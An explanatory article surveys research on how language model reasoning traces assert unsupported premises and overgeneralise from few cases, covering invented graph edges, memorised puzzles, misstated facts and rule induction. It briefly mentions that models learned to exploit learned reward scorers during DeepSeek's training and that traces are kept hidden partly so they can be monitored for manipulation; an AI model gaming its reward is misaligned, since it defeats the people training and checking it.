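# Unsupported premises and overgeneralisation in language model reasoning traces

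## Reasoning traces and what it means for a step to be supported

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a large language model writes out before it answers a question. People read traces to decide whether to trust an answer, developers read them to find where a model went wrong, and programs score them. Two faults recur in the steps. The model asserts a fact that nothing supports, or it draws a conclusion about all cases from a few of them.

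The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the material into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents that a search added to the question. Most evaluation methods then split the trace into steps, often at the end of each sentence or at each blank line. Models format their text differently, so a step can be a single equation in one trace and a whole paragraph in another.

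### How models came to write traces

The first traces came from prompting. Nye and colleagues had already given models a "scratchpad" for intermediate computations, mainly for work on programs, according to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then gave models prompts with a few examples that included the steps of a solution, where earlier prompts had included only questions and answers. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Kojima and colleagues got models to write steps without examples, using the instruction "let's think step by step".

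Developers later trained models to reason step by step, rather than relying on prompts, through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained this way to work through a problem before replying. OpenAI published neither the traces nor the training recipe. DeepSeek released both the traces and a description of the method with its R1 model. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, call R1 the first highly capable reasoning model to give access to its traces.

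The training method explains a good deal about what traces look like. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by sampling 16 outputs for each question and scoring each output on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between designated tags. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning with a learned model, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers, and neither of the two rules covered that content. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training, and the responses grew steadily longer as the model began to recheck its work and try alternatives. The responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.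 When it trained R1 to be helpful on general questions, it judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

Reasoning traces are long. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) split responses into steps at blank lines and found dozens to more than a hundred steps per response with the models' thinking mode off, and hundreds to more than a thousand with it on.

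### The trace, the summary and the written solution

Most users of commercial models never see that text. OpenAI hid o1's trace for several reasons, including competitive advantage and monitoring. The company wanted to be able to check the trace for signs of manipulation, for example, which meant not training the model to make the trace look acceptable. It did not want to show users the unpolished text, so it showed them a summary written by a model.

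That arrangement has become the norm. OpenAI's current developer documentation offers an optional summary but no raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to the feature in its Claude models, explains that a different model writes the summary, and that the newest models hide even the summary unless a developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries. Developers cannot always turn the hidden reasoning off, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to do so. The exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) gives developers the full trace of its open models but advises them not to show it to end users.

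The written solution, the explanation or proof given with the answer, is a third text. It is usually much tidier than the trace. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes traces in which a model may assign a wrong value to a variable, notice the inconsistency, start again, or raise a supposition that it never settles. The final response presents a single fluent line of argument. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) measured the contrast by sorting steps with a scheme from education research. Evaluation steps made up 18.8% of the traces and 5.4% of the final outputs. Recalling facts and applying procedures accounted for nearly three quarters of the steps in the outputs.

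Whether an unsupported claim counts as a fault depends partly on whether it appears in the reasoning trace or the written solution. "Suppose the two values are equal" is harmless in a trace if the model tests the idea and drops it, but a solution that states this as fact needs to give a reason. A solution may also state a claim without support even though the model checked it at length in the hidden trace.

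Many studies nevertheless examine only the last text, and some do not examine even that. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) observes that researchers still judge reasoning models mostly by whether the final answer is correct. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) do examine steps, and they distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it. They had GPT-5 produce solutions in six formats, averaging about four steps, and showed them to 50 people. Since OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its commercial models, such results describe written solutions and may not apply to a trace of a thousand steps.

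### Premises, conclusions and where support comes from

A step's premises are the statements it relies on, and its conclusion is what it draws from them. A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A premise is grounded if a reader can trace it to the prompt, a source document or accepted background knowledge.

An invented example shows the terms at work. An engineer gives a model a log and asks what state a web service is in. The log contains one error, from the login page of one server. The model writes:

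1. The log shows an error on one server's login page.
2. All the servers share one database.
3. So the whole service is down.

Step 1 is grounded because the log is in the prompt. Step 2 is an *unsupported premise*. The prompt does not say how many databases there are, step 1 does not imply it, and it is not general knowledge, since the number varies between services. Step 3 is an *overgeneralisation* because it draws a conclusion about the entire service from one page on one server.

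An unsupported step may still be true. The servers may well share a database, and the service may well be down. Step 2 is unsupported because a reader with only the log and ordinary knowledge has no reason to believe it. Either fault can also occur without the other. If the engineer had attached a diagram showing a single shared database, step 2 would be supported, but step 3 would still not follow, because nothing connects the login error to the database. If the log had instead shown every server failing on every page, the conclusion would be reasonable even without step 2.

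So support can come from three places. The prompt is the easiest to check because the reader can look at it directly. Earlier steps can also supply premises, but these are only as reliable as the steps themselves. If the model went on to write "so no customer can log in", that step would follow from step 3 but would be an accumulation error, meaning a valid inference from a faulty step.

The third place, background knowledge, causes most of the difficulty. No trace could state everything it relies on about arithmetic, the calendar or the meaning of words, so some knowledge has to come from outside, and how much is a matter of judgement. *VeriCoT* (2025) shows where that judgement enters even when software does the checking. The system translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language with exact rules of inference, and tests whether what it has already established entails the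 new step. If not, it looks for further premises in the supplied context or in common sense, and it labels the step "ungrounded" if it finds no consistent set of premises that would entail the step. The inference test is exact, but deciding what counts as common sense takes judgement, and a lenient checker might accept "the servers share a database".

### What ordinary argument leaves out

People often leave premises out of their arguments, and this is not an error in itself. For example, "She was born in 2015, so she can't vote" omits the current date and the voting age. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. The omitted premise may be true or false, and the useful test is to write it out and ask whether it is grounded.

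Writing out a missing premise takes some care, because there is nearly always one that would rescue the argument. The login example becomes valid if a reader adds "whenever one login page fails, the whole service is down". But that sentence is plainly false of many services, and adding it only moves the fault from the inference to the premise. Researchers who automate this kind of reconstruction need premises that link the stated premise to the conclusion. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (2021) had a model generate the missing premise from a stated premise and conclusion. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) asked a newer model for one, two or three statements linking the two. For comparison, its experiments also included unhelpful statements, which together with the stated premise either contradicted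 the conclusion or left it undecided.

A logical gap is a step whose conclusion does not follow from what has been stated because a justification is missing. There is no agreed line between such a gap and a premise too obvious to state. Lee and Hockenmaier give an example in which one group of annotators marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in an explanation, and another group marked it as unnecessary. If people disagree about a sentence that trivial, counts of missing premises will depend partly on the annotator.

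### Deduction and induction

Validity is a standard for deduction, which Descartes described as inferring something "as following necessarily from some other propositions which are known with certainty". If the premises of a deduction are true, so is the conclusion, and the conclusion doesn't go beyond them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) quote Descartes' description in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide to evaluating models, to support their account of reasoning as movement through intermediate steps.

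An inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises. If someone tests two hundred batteries from a factory and all of them hold their charge, they will conclude that the factory's batteries are good. The next one could still fail, so the inference is not strictly valid, but that is not a good reason to reject it. An inductive conclusion needs enough cases, and those cases need to resemble the ones it covers. An overgeneralisation fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

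A large sample is not enough to support a generalisation, as a test question reproduced by Nwadike and colleagues illustrates. In the question, a report finds that a special education programme improves the later school success of the children aged three to five who took part, and someone concludes that a similar programme would help all children. According to the answer key, the flaw is that many of the children studied had already received some other education, which the investigators did not know. A larger study with the same mix of children would have had the same problem.

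Mathematics is stricter. A pattern that holds for the first thousand whole numbers is good evidence for a conjecture, but it is no part of a proof that the pattern holds for all whole numbers. (Mathematical induction is deductive, despite its name. It proves a first case and then proves that each case implies the next.) Checking a few examples in a trace may therefore be sensible while a model is looking for an idea, but using them in place of a proof in the written solution is a serious fault.

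### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

In logic, an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This definition is slightly too strict for reasoning traces, because readers often cannot establish that a premise is true and many good steps are inductive. Here, written reasoning is sound if its premises have support and its conclusions are no stronger than the premises allow.

Faithfulness is a different property, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish the two and point out that a trace can accurately report what a model relied on and still be wrong. They call the other property "validity", using the word broadly for steps that are correct and consistent with one another. If the model in the login example really relied on the idea of a shared database, its trace is faithful but unsound. A trace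 would be sound but unfaithful if another model reported an outage because the engineer's question suggested one, then justified that answer with a flawless argument from the log.

Soundness and faithfulness also require different tests. A reader can judge soundness from the prompt, the text and some knowledge of the subject. Judging faithfulness requires editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. For example, one could change step 2 to "each server has its own database" and let the model continue. If its answer is still that the whole service is down, the original sentence probably had little effect on the answer. Researchers disagree about how often answers depend on the trace, but that doesn't affect whether a premise is supported.

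The term "faithfulness" can be confusing because it has two uses. Lee and Hockenmaier report that it more commonly refers to whether the text is consistent with the query or the earlier steps, which is a matter of soundness. The less common use concerns the process inside the model.

### Four criteria for judging a step

Their survey brings some order to the terms by sorting the standards that researchers apply into four groups:

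- Groundedness: the step is factually true according to the query.
- Validity: the step contains no error of inference or calculation, which in some studies means that the earlier steps entail it and in others only that it does not contradict them.
- Coherence: the earlier steps have supplied whatever the step needs, so that "next, we add 42 to 16" fails if the 42 appears from nowhere.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct final answer.

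A step can fail several of these criteria at once. Step 3 of the login example is invalid on the stricter reading, since one error on one page does not entail an outage, but it passes on the looser reading because nothing in the trace contradicts it. Step 2 is harder to judge because the survey illustrates groundedness with a step that conflicts with the query, such as giving a musician's birthplace as Chicago when the retrieved document lists New York. The log in the login example has no bearing on whether there is a shared database, so a checker that looks only for contradictions will pass step 2, while one that requires positive support will reject it.

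A step can have utility even if it fails the other three criteria. If the service does turn out to be down, the two bad steps led to the right answer. This is common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with the errors marked, in which as many as 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level questions had faulty reasoning behind them.

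## How a trace comes to assert facts it was not given

In the login example, the model wrote that all the servers share one database, although nothing in the log supported this. Researchers have found several ways that unsupported claims like this get into a trace. A model may add details to the problem in the prompt, or carry them over from a similar problem it has memorised. It may misstate a fact that it gets right when asked about it alone. It may also treat vague or missing evidence as if it settled the question. There is good evidence that each of these errors happens, but much less about why.

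### Adding to the problem in the prompt

The clearest cases come from problems where the prompt contains every relevant fact, because any fact the trace adds is then an error. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to give each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

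Suppose a model is asked to colour four vertices, numbered 0 to 3, with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The edges are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 0–3, which form a square, so 0 and 2 can be red while 1 and 3 are blue. If the model writes halfway through its trace that there is also an edge between 0 and 2, then vertices 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle, which needs three colours, and the model will conclude that the task is impossible. Every step after the invented edge may be valid, but the answer is wrong.

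One extra edge can have the same effect in a larger graph. A sample prompt from the study gives a graph with eight vertices and 21 edges, which can be coloured with four colours if vertices 5 and 7 share a colour. If a model adds the edge 5–7, then vertices 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 all have edges to one another and need five colours.

The study's prompts listed every edge and asked for a colouring, or for the word "Impossible" if there was none. One version of each prompt presented the problem as mathematics. The other described people at a party who did not want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends. Heyman and Zylberberg tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, some at several levels of reasoning effort.

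With four vertices and two colours, the models made errors in at most 1–2% of attempts. With eight vertices and four colours, the results varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the solvable problems in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the party version. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the mathematical version, and only two and five respectively in 2,500 attempts at the party version. For almost every model, the most common mistake was to call a solvable problem impossible. Invented edges would produce this mistake, because an extra edge can only make a graph harder to colour.

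Heyman and Zylberberg then searched the models' text for edges that were not in the prompt, using programs to find candidates and checking these by hand. Their counts are approximate minimums. OpenAI and Google hide their models' traces, so for o3-mini and Gemini the search covered only the explanations that came with the answers. When a model wrongly answered "Impossible", they checked whether the invented edge would have made the graph unsolvable. It would have in 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 such answers to the mathematical version and 15 of Gemini's 16 to the party version, but in only 17 of the 143 that Grok 3 Mini gave to the mathematical version at low effort. Invented edges therefore explain most of these errors in some models and few in others.

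An invented edge's presence in a trace does not prove that it caused the answer, since the trace may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Many traces also contained an invented edge but still ended in the right answer, sometimes because the model noticed the mistake. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore designed a test that depended only on final answers. The models had most often invented edges between the highest-numbered vertices, 6 and 7, or between George and Heather, the last two people on the party list. So they generated solvable graphs that lacked this edge and would become unsolvable with it. Almost every model made more errors on these graphs than on other solvable graphs with a similar number of edges. Graphs selected this way may also have more places where a single extra edge would rule out every solution, but the result is still good evidence that invented edges cause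 wrong answers.

The same study undermined Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier explanation that the errors came from weakness at searching through possibilities. They had based this on models doing worse on graphs that are hard to colour one vertex at a time without backtracking, but those graphs also tended to have more edges. Among graphs with equal numbers of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to do better on the ones that should have been harder to search.

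Models at more capable settings had almost no trouble with eight vertices, so Heyman and Zylberberg gave o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, graphs with twelve vertices and six colours. Error rates were at most a few per cent but much higher than on the smaller graphs, and invented edges explained most of the wrong "Impossible" answers in three of the four combinations of model and prompt version. This suggests that stronger models make the same mistake on larger problems. All of the models in the study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results do not establish whether newer models still make it.

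### Confusing the trace with the prompt

It is less clear why a model would invent an edge. The full list of edges stays within the model's context window, so running out of context does not explain the error. Heyman and Zylberberg offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. They suggest that models may fail to distinguish the prompt from the less reliable text of their own unfinished trace. A model could then treat an edge it mentioned while exploring an idea as one listed in the prompt. To address this, they propose marking the two kinds of text differently inside the model. They also suspect that models represent later items in a sequence less distinctly, which would explain why invented edges so often joined the last two vertices.

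The closest test of the first idea is *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), which adapted a psychology experiment on how people distinguish what they saw from what they imagined. Six models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families worked through pairs of words. In some pairs the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second, while in others the model made up the second word. The models then had to say where each second word had come from.

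When the question came straight after each pair, the models correctly identified all of their own words. When it came after a whole block of pairs, without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. They attributed the rest of their own words to the user, which is the confusion that Heyman and Zylberberg's conjecture requires.

However, the models credited the user with 76% of the words that were the user's and 62% of those that were not, so they were mostly inclined to answer "the user" regardless of the source. One version of Gemma misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 sessions. The models also wrote no reasoning traces, and recalling the source of a word is different from relying on that word in an argument. The experiment makes the conjecture more plausible, but nobody has shown that this confusion produces invented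 edges.

### Importing premises from a familiar puzzle

Some unsupported premises have a more recognisable origin. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles by hand to make 149 variants with different answers. Many of the variants are trivial. In one classic puzzle, an ant stands on each corner of a triangle, and each ant starts walking along an edge in a random direction. The question is how likely it is that any two collide. The ants avoid each other in only two of the eight combinations of directions (all clockwise or all anticlockwise), so the answer is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can never meet head-on and the answer is zero.

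Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", replacing the prompt's premise with the one from the classic puzzle.

Another variant asks a condemned man to choose between three rooms, which hold a raging fire, trained gunmen, and lions that have not eaten for three days. In the usual version the lions have not eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is safe. A model given the three-day version still chose the lions, on the grounds that lions cannot survive that long without food or water. The model seems to have recalled the usual answer and then supplied a false premise that would make it correct.

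The models solved nearly all of the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%, while GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

Some of these failures were due to the puzzles rather than to recall. A careful reader might take "randomly pick the clockwise direction" for a wording mistake. Another variant describes a dog that crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and the scoring rules gave no credit for any other explanation, such as a frozen river, however plausible. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how often models fell back on the familiar version.

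Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the faulty premises in traces from the five open models. Premises that were true but insufficient for the conclusion made up 24–27%, assumptions with no basis in the puzzle 21–23%, and distortions of the clues 18–22%. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 traces and GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 71% of the time.

The study infers from the wrong answers that the models were recalling the original puzzles, but it did not measure how well each model had memorised them. A prompt that banned memorised solutions, outside knowledge and assumptions about anything unstated raised the open models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. However, the prompt also told models to read the problem twice, work step by step and check their answer, so the gain may have had little to do with the ban.

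Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested the role of memory more directly. They removed the trick from each of 30 riddles by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle needs no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the real riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones.

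To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is only a correlation, but the memory explanation predicts it, whereas a model that was bad at riddles would do badly on both versions.

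The effect persisted in leading models of early 2026, but to different degrees. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop between the two versions and answered 91% of all items correctly. However, no model in this experiment used its thinking mode, and each gave only a one-sentence explanation. The earlier puzzle study suggests that reasoning helps, since o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning at length also did not eliminate the error, since o3 still failed on about 40% of the variants.

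### Misstating a fact the model knows

A trace can also contain a plainly false statement, such as a botched multiplication. The model may not know the fact, but it may also misstate a fact it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model may answer a question correctly repeatedly, then give a false answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the wording.

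Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, investigated how often this happens within traces. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as a judge. For each wrong answer, the judge looked for the earliest sentence that made the reasoning go wrong, then classified that sentence as either a contradiction of the problem or an earlier step, or a factual error in its own right. Factual errors here cover mistakes in arithmetic, algebra and the use of theorems.

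If the error was factual, the judge rewrote the sentence as a self-contained question that tested only that fact and had a definite answer. For example, if a trace stated that the derivative of x³ − 3x is 3x³ − 3 (it is 3x² − 3), the question would be "Let f(x) = x³ − 3x. Find and simplify the expression for the derivative." Hu and colleagues then gave the same small model only this question. If the model still got it wrong, they counted the error as a gap in its knowledge. If it answered correctly, they concluded that the surrounding reasoning had caused the error.

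Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave wrong answers to about a third of the problems, mostly because of errors on facts that it got right in isolation. These errors accounted for 22.8% of all the problems, contradictions for 7.1% and gaps in knowledge for 3.8%. Errors on facts the model got right in isolation therefore made up 68% of the wrong answers, hence the study's figure of nearly 70%. The exact share depends on the judge. When GPT-OSS-120B classified the same traces, it was 59%, though this was still the largest group.

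The procedure does not show that context caused these errors. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets a certain calculation wrong one time in ten will usually get it right when asked again, whatever text surrounds it. The procedure does not rerun the step several times in its original setting to see whether the error comes back, so it cannot separate such slips from the effect of context. It does establish that most of the errors did not come from a lack of knowledge.

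Hu and colleagues' evidence for the influence of context includes a separate experiment in which the larger model added misleading but irrelevant statements to standard mathematics questions without changing the answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 81.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by about six percentage points on two harder sets. So irrelevant text can make a model fail at problems it can otherwise solve. But the distracting text was in the prompt and was meant to mislead. A model's own earlier steps are usually relevant and not written to deceive, so their effect could be smaller.

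The diagnosis covers only the two Qwen models, which are tiny by current standards. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) provides some evidence on larger, later models. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning on tasks with strict constraints. Reasoning greatly reduced constraint violations in both models but raised their rate of factual distortion by six percentage points. The comparison does not show whether the models would have stated the same facts correctly if asked about them alone.

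### Relying on missing or vague evidence

Most of the errors so far are statements that a reader could show to be false, but a trace can also fail because its statements are too vague or too thinly supported to justify the answer. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, working in Korean, was asked what fraction of the world's population lived in low-income and lower-middle-income countries in 1997. It wrote that it had no detailed data, reasoned that the group included populous countries such as China and India, estimated that the share "may be over 40%", and ended by suggesting either 40% or 55%.

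*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 65,000 traces from six models in English, Spanish, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The questions were multiple-choice and mostly about history, politics and global facts. The researchers machine-translated the traces into English and removed the final answers. They then used another model, Llama 4 Scout, to identify which option, if any, the remaining reasoning supported. If its choice differed from the original model's answer, the trace counted as inconsistent. This tests soundness, meaning whether the text supports the answer, and not whether the text produced it.

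Two experts read about 100 traces and noted recurring faults, which the researchers turned into a list of error types. The judge then applied this list to the whole collection. "Ambiguous facts", claims too vague or incomplete to support the conclusion, accounted for 24% of the errors. "Unsupported claims", given without any explanation or data, accounted for 23%, and illogical leaps for 18%. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble grounding their claims than avoiding contradictions.

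The study's standard for support is stricter than the one set out earlier because it makes little allowance for background knowledge. For example, the judge flagged a trace for stating without data that Africa has the highest rate of population growth, although this is well known and the question came with no documents to cite. The 23% therefore includes both inventions and true statements that most readers would accept.

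The same example casts doubt on the judge. The trace rejects option A, on the ground that Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and argues for option D, but the judge recorded the trace as supporting A. On 24 traces where two human annotators had agreed on the answer, the judge chose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of traces that the judge found inconsistent.

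| Model | English | Spanish | Ukrainian | Arabic | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 |

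The average rate for the four languages in non-Latin scripts was about two to three times the rate for English and Spanish, depending on the model. Ovalle and colleagues found a smaller difference when they grouped the languages by how much text is available in them, and suggest that the models have a bias related to script.

The figures for individual languages only weakly support that explanation. Ukrainian uses the Cyrillic alphabet, yet its rates are close to those for Spanish in most of the models. Much of the gap comes from Korean, and without it the ratio would fall below two to one in four of the six models. Among traces that reached the correct answer, Korean had rates of 6–9%, compared with less than 3% in every other language. Poor translation from Korean may be partly responsible, since it could have made sound reasoning look inconsistent. The researchers checked translation quality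 on only 30 Spanish traces, two of which contained errors. The cause of the measured gap between languages is still conjecture.

Thinking mode made Qwen3-32B's traces more consistent in five of the six languages. However, in the languages with less available text, the judge flagged unsupported claims in 27% of the model's responses, compared with 18% in the others. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that a long trace may drift away from well-supported claims when a model is weaker in the language, but they did not test this by varying trace length. The newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so it is not known whether the differences between languages persist in current models.

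## How a trace comes to generalise from too few cases

In the last step of the login example, the model inferred an outage of the whole service from one error on one page. A step like this can look reasonable because the evidence is real and consistent with the conclusion. The fault is easiest to see in mathematics, where a claim about all cases needs a proof.

### Examples and proof

A universal claim covers every member of a domain, such as every whole number. A single counterexample refutes it, but examples that fit the claim prove it only if they include every member.

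The expression n² + n + 41 is a well-known example of a pattern that holds for many cases and then fails. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 it gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime. The values remain prime up to n = 39, which gives 1,601. A model that tested all of these values would find forty primes and no exceptions. But n = 40 gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41², or 1,681, which is not prime.

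Someone could also find a counterexample by examining the form of the expression, without testing any small numbers. If n is a multiple of 41, all three terms are multiples of 41, so the total is too. For example, the value at n = 41 is 41 × 43.

One legitimate way to support a claim about every n is to prove it for an arbitrary n. Suppose the claim is that the same expression, n² + n + 41, is always odd. n² + n equals n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers, one of which must be even. So n² + n is even, and adding 41 makes the total odd. The argument assumes only that n is a whole number.

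Mathematical induction proves the same claim differently. The value at n = 0 is 41, which is odd. Moving from n to n + 1 adds 2n + 2, which is even, so if one value is odd, the next one is too.

The last option is an exhaustive check. The claim that the expression is prime for every n from 0 to 39 has only forty cases, so testing them all proves it. An exhaustive check can also settle a claim about infinitely many numbers if an argument first reduces them to a few cases. For example, n² + n + 41 is never divisible by 3. Every n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and that remainder determines the remainder of the expression. So it is enough to check n = 0, 1 and 2, which give 41, 43 and 47, and none of these is divisible by 3.

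So three tested values can prove a claim about all whole numbers if the trace includes a reason why the untested cases must behave like the tested ones. Without such a reason, even forty tested values can fail to prove the claim.

Trying small cases is a sensible way to find a conjecture. The only error is treating the conjecture as proved, as when a proof of an inequality rests on a few test values. This error may be hard to spot in a long trace, because the model can test some values and then rely on the general claim hundreds of steps later.

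### Inferring a hidden rule

Often a model cannot prove its conclusion because the task is to infer a rule from examples. Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, using transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice games and blackjack. They mixed ordinary rules with ones they had invented. In chess, for example, one piece might move any number of squares diagonally, as a bishop does, while another moved in a straight line and then shifted one square diagonally. The models saw only the play and its outcomes, and had to state the rules. There were 225 chess transcripts, and a piece might appear as few as three times in a single transcript.

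The study compared four models trained to reason at length with four that were not. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the six special chess rules, GPT-4o averaged 41% and the reasoning model o3 averaged 17%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 31% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14%. The reasoning models also did worse on the special rules of the other games.

Jin and colleagues found a gap between models trained to reason and models that were not. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step changed its accuracy on each special chess rule by at most two percentage points, so writing out steps was not enough to cause the problem.

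To explain it, the study describes reasoning as the gradual correction of a belief. At each step the model poses a sub-question, answers it and adjusts its belief accordingly. The remaining error after step k is

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

where α measures how well the sub-question targets what the model still has wrong, γ is how far the model shifts its belief, and εₖ is random error in the answer. This gives three ways to fail. In a breakdown error, the model asks the wrong sub-question, so α is zero or negative and the step leaves the error as it was or enlarges it. In a solving error, the model answers a sensible sub-question badly. In a summary error, it stops too early or too late, or misstates a rule that it had worked out correctly.

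The study also presents a theorem that the expected error falls until some ideal number of steps and then rises. The theorem fails in the simplest case, where α and γ are positive constants. The expected squared error after N steps is then C + (b − C)ρ²ᴺ, where b is the squared error at the start, ρ is 1 − γα, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, the error moves steadily towards C, so it cannot fall and then rise. The study's evidence that long reasoning does harm is therefore experimental. In one experiment, telling o3 to stay within 1,000 tokens and stop once the answer was evident raised its average on the special chess rules from 17% to 30%.

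Annotators sorted the failed traces of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini by type of error. They divided solving errors into invented rules, overgeneralisation and misplaced arithmetic. The table pools the counts for the three models and gives each type as a percentage of failures.

| Game | Failures | Breakdown | Invented rule | Over-generalisation | Misplaced arithmetic | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
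| Chess | 3,659 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 50.2 | 4.8 |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 47.4 | 5.8 |
| Dice | 151 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 57.6 | 4.6 |
| Blackjack | 191 | 7.9 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 46.6 | 4.7 |

One of the chess traces shows how overgeneralisation happens. The true rule was that the piece moves exactly three squares in one direction and then one square downward. The model described a move from g4 to f7 as "three squares diagonally", although the column changes by one and the row by three. It noted that earlier moves had also ended three or four squares away, considered a rule based on distance, and wrote "I'll go with that". It finally answered that the piece can move three or four squares in any direction. This rule allows many moves that were not among the examples, and the model did not look for a reason to exclude them.

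The share of overgeneralisation in the broader sense is probably higher than the table shows. In one example of misplaced arithmetic, the model measured a few moves and concluded that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about eight, which is also a broad rule drawn from a few cases. The annotators agreed well on the three main types of failure, but the study gives no separate figure for their agreement on the kinds of solving error.

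The instructions also encouraged overgeneralisation. They told models not to use phrases such as "it might be" or "perhaps", and to state only the rule that best explained the transcript. A model with only three examples could not report that several rules were plausible. The final answers are therefore poor evidence of how confident the models would have been without these instructions, although the traces still show how the models settled on a rule.

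Inferring a rule is also harder for models than applying one. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models arithmetic that followed an altered rule. Most models given the rule in words, with no examples, could outperform a model given 512 examples but not the rule. The models usually applied their own proposed rules correctly, but those rules seldom matched the real one.

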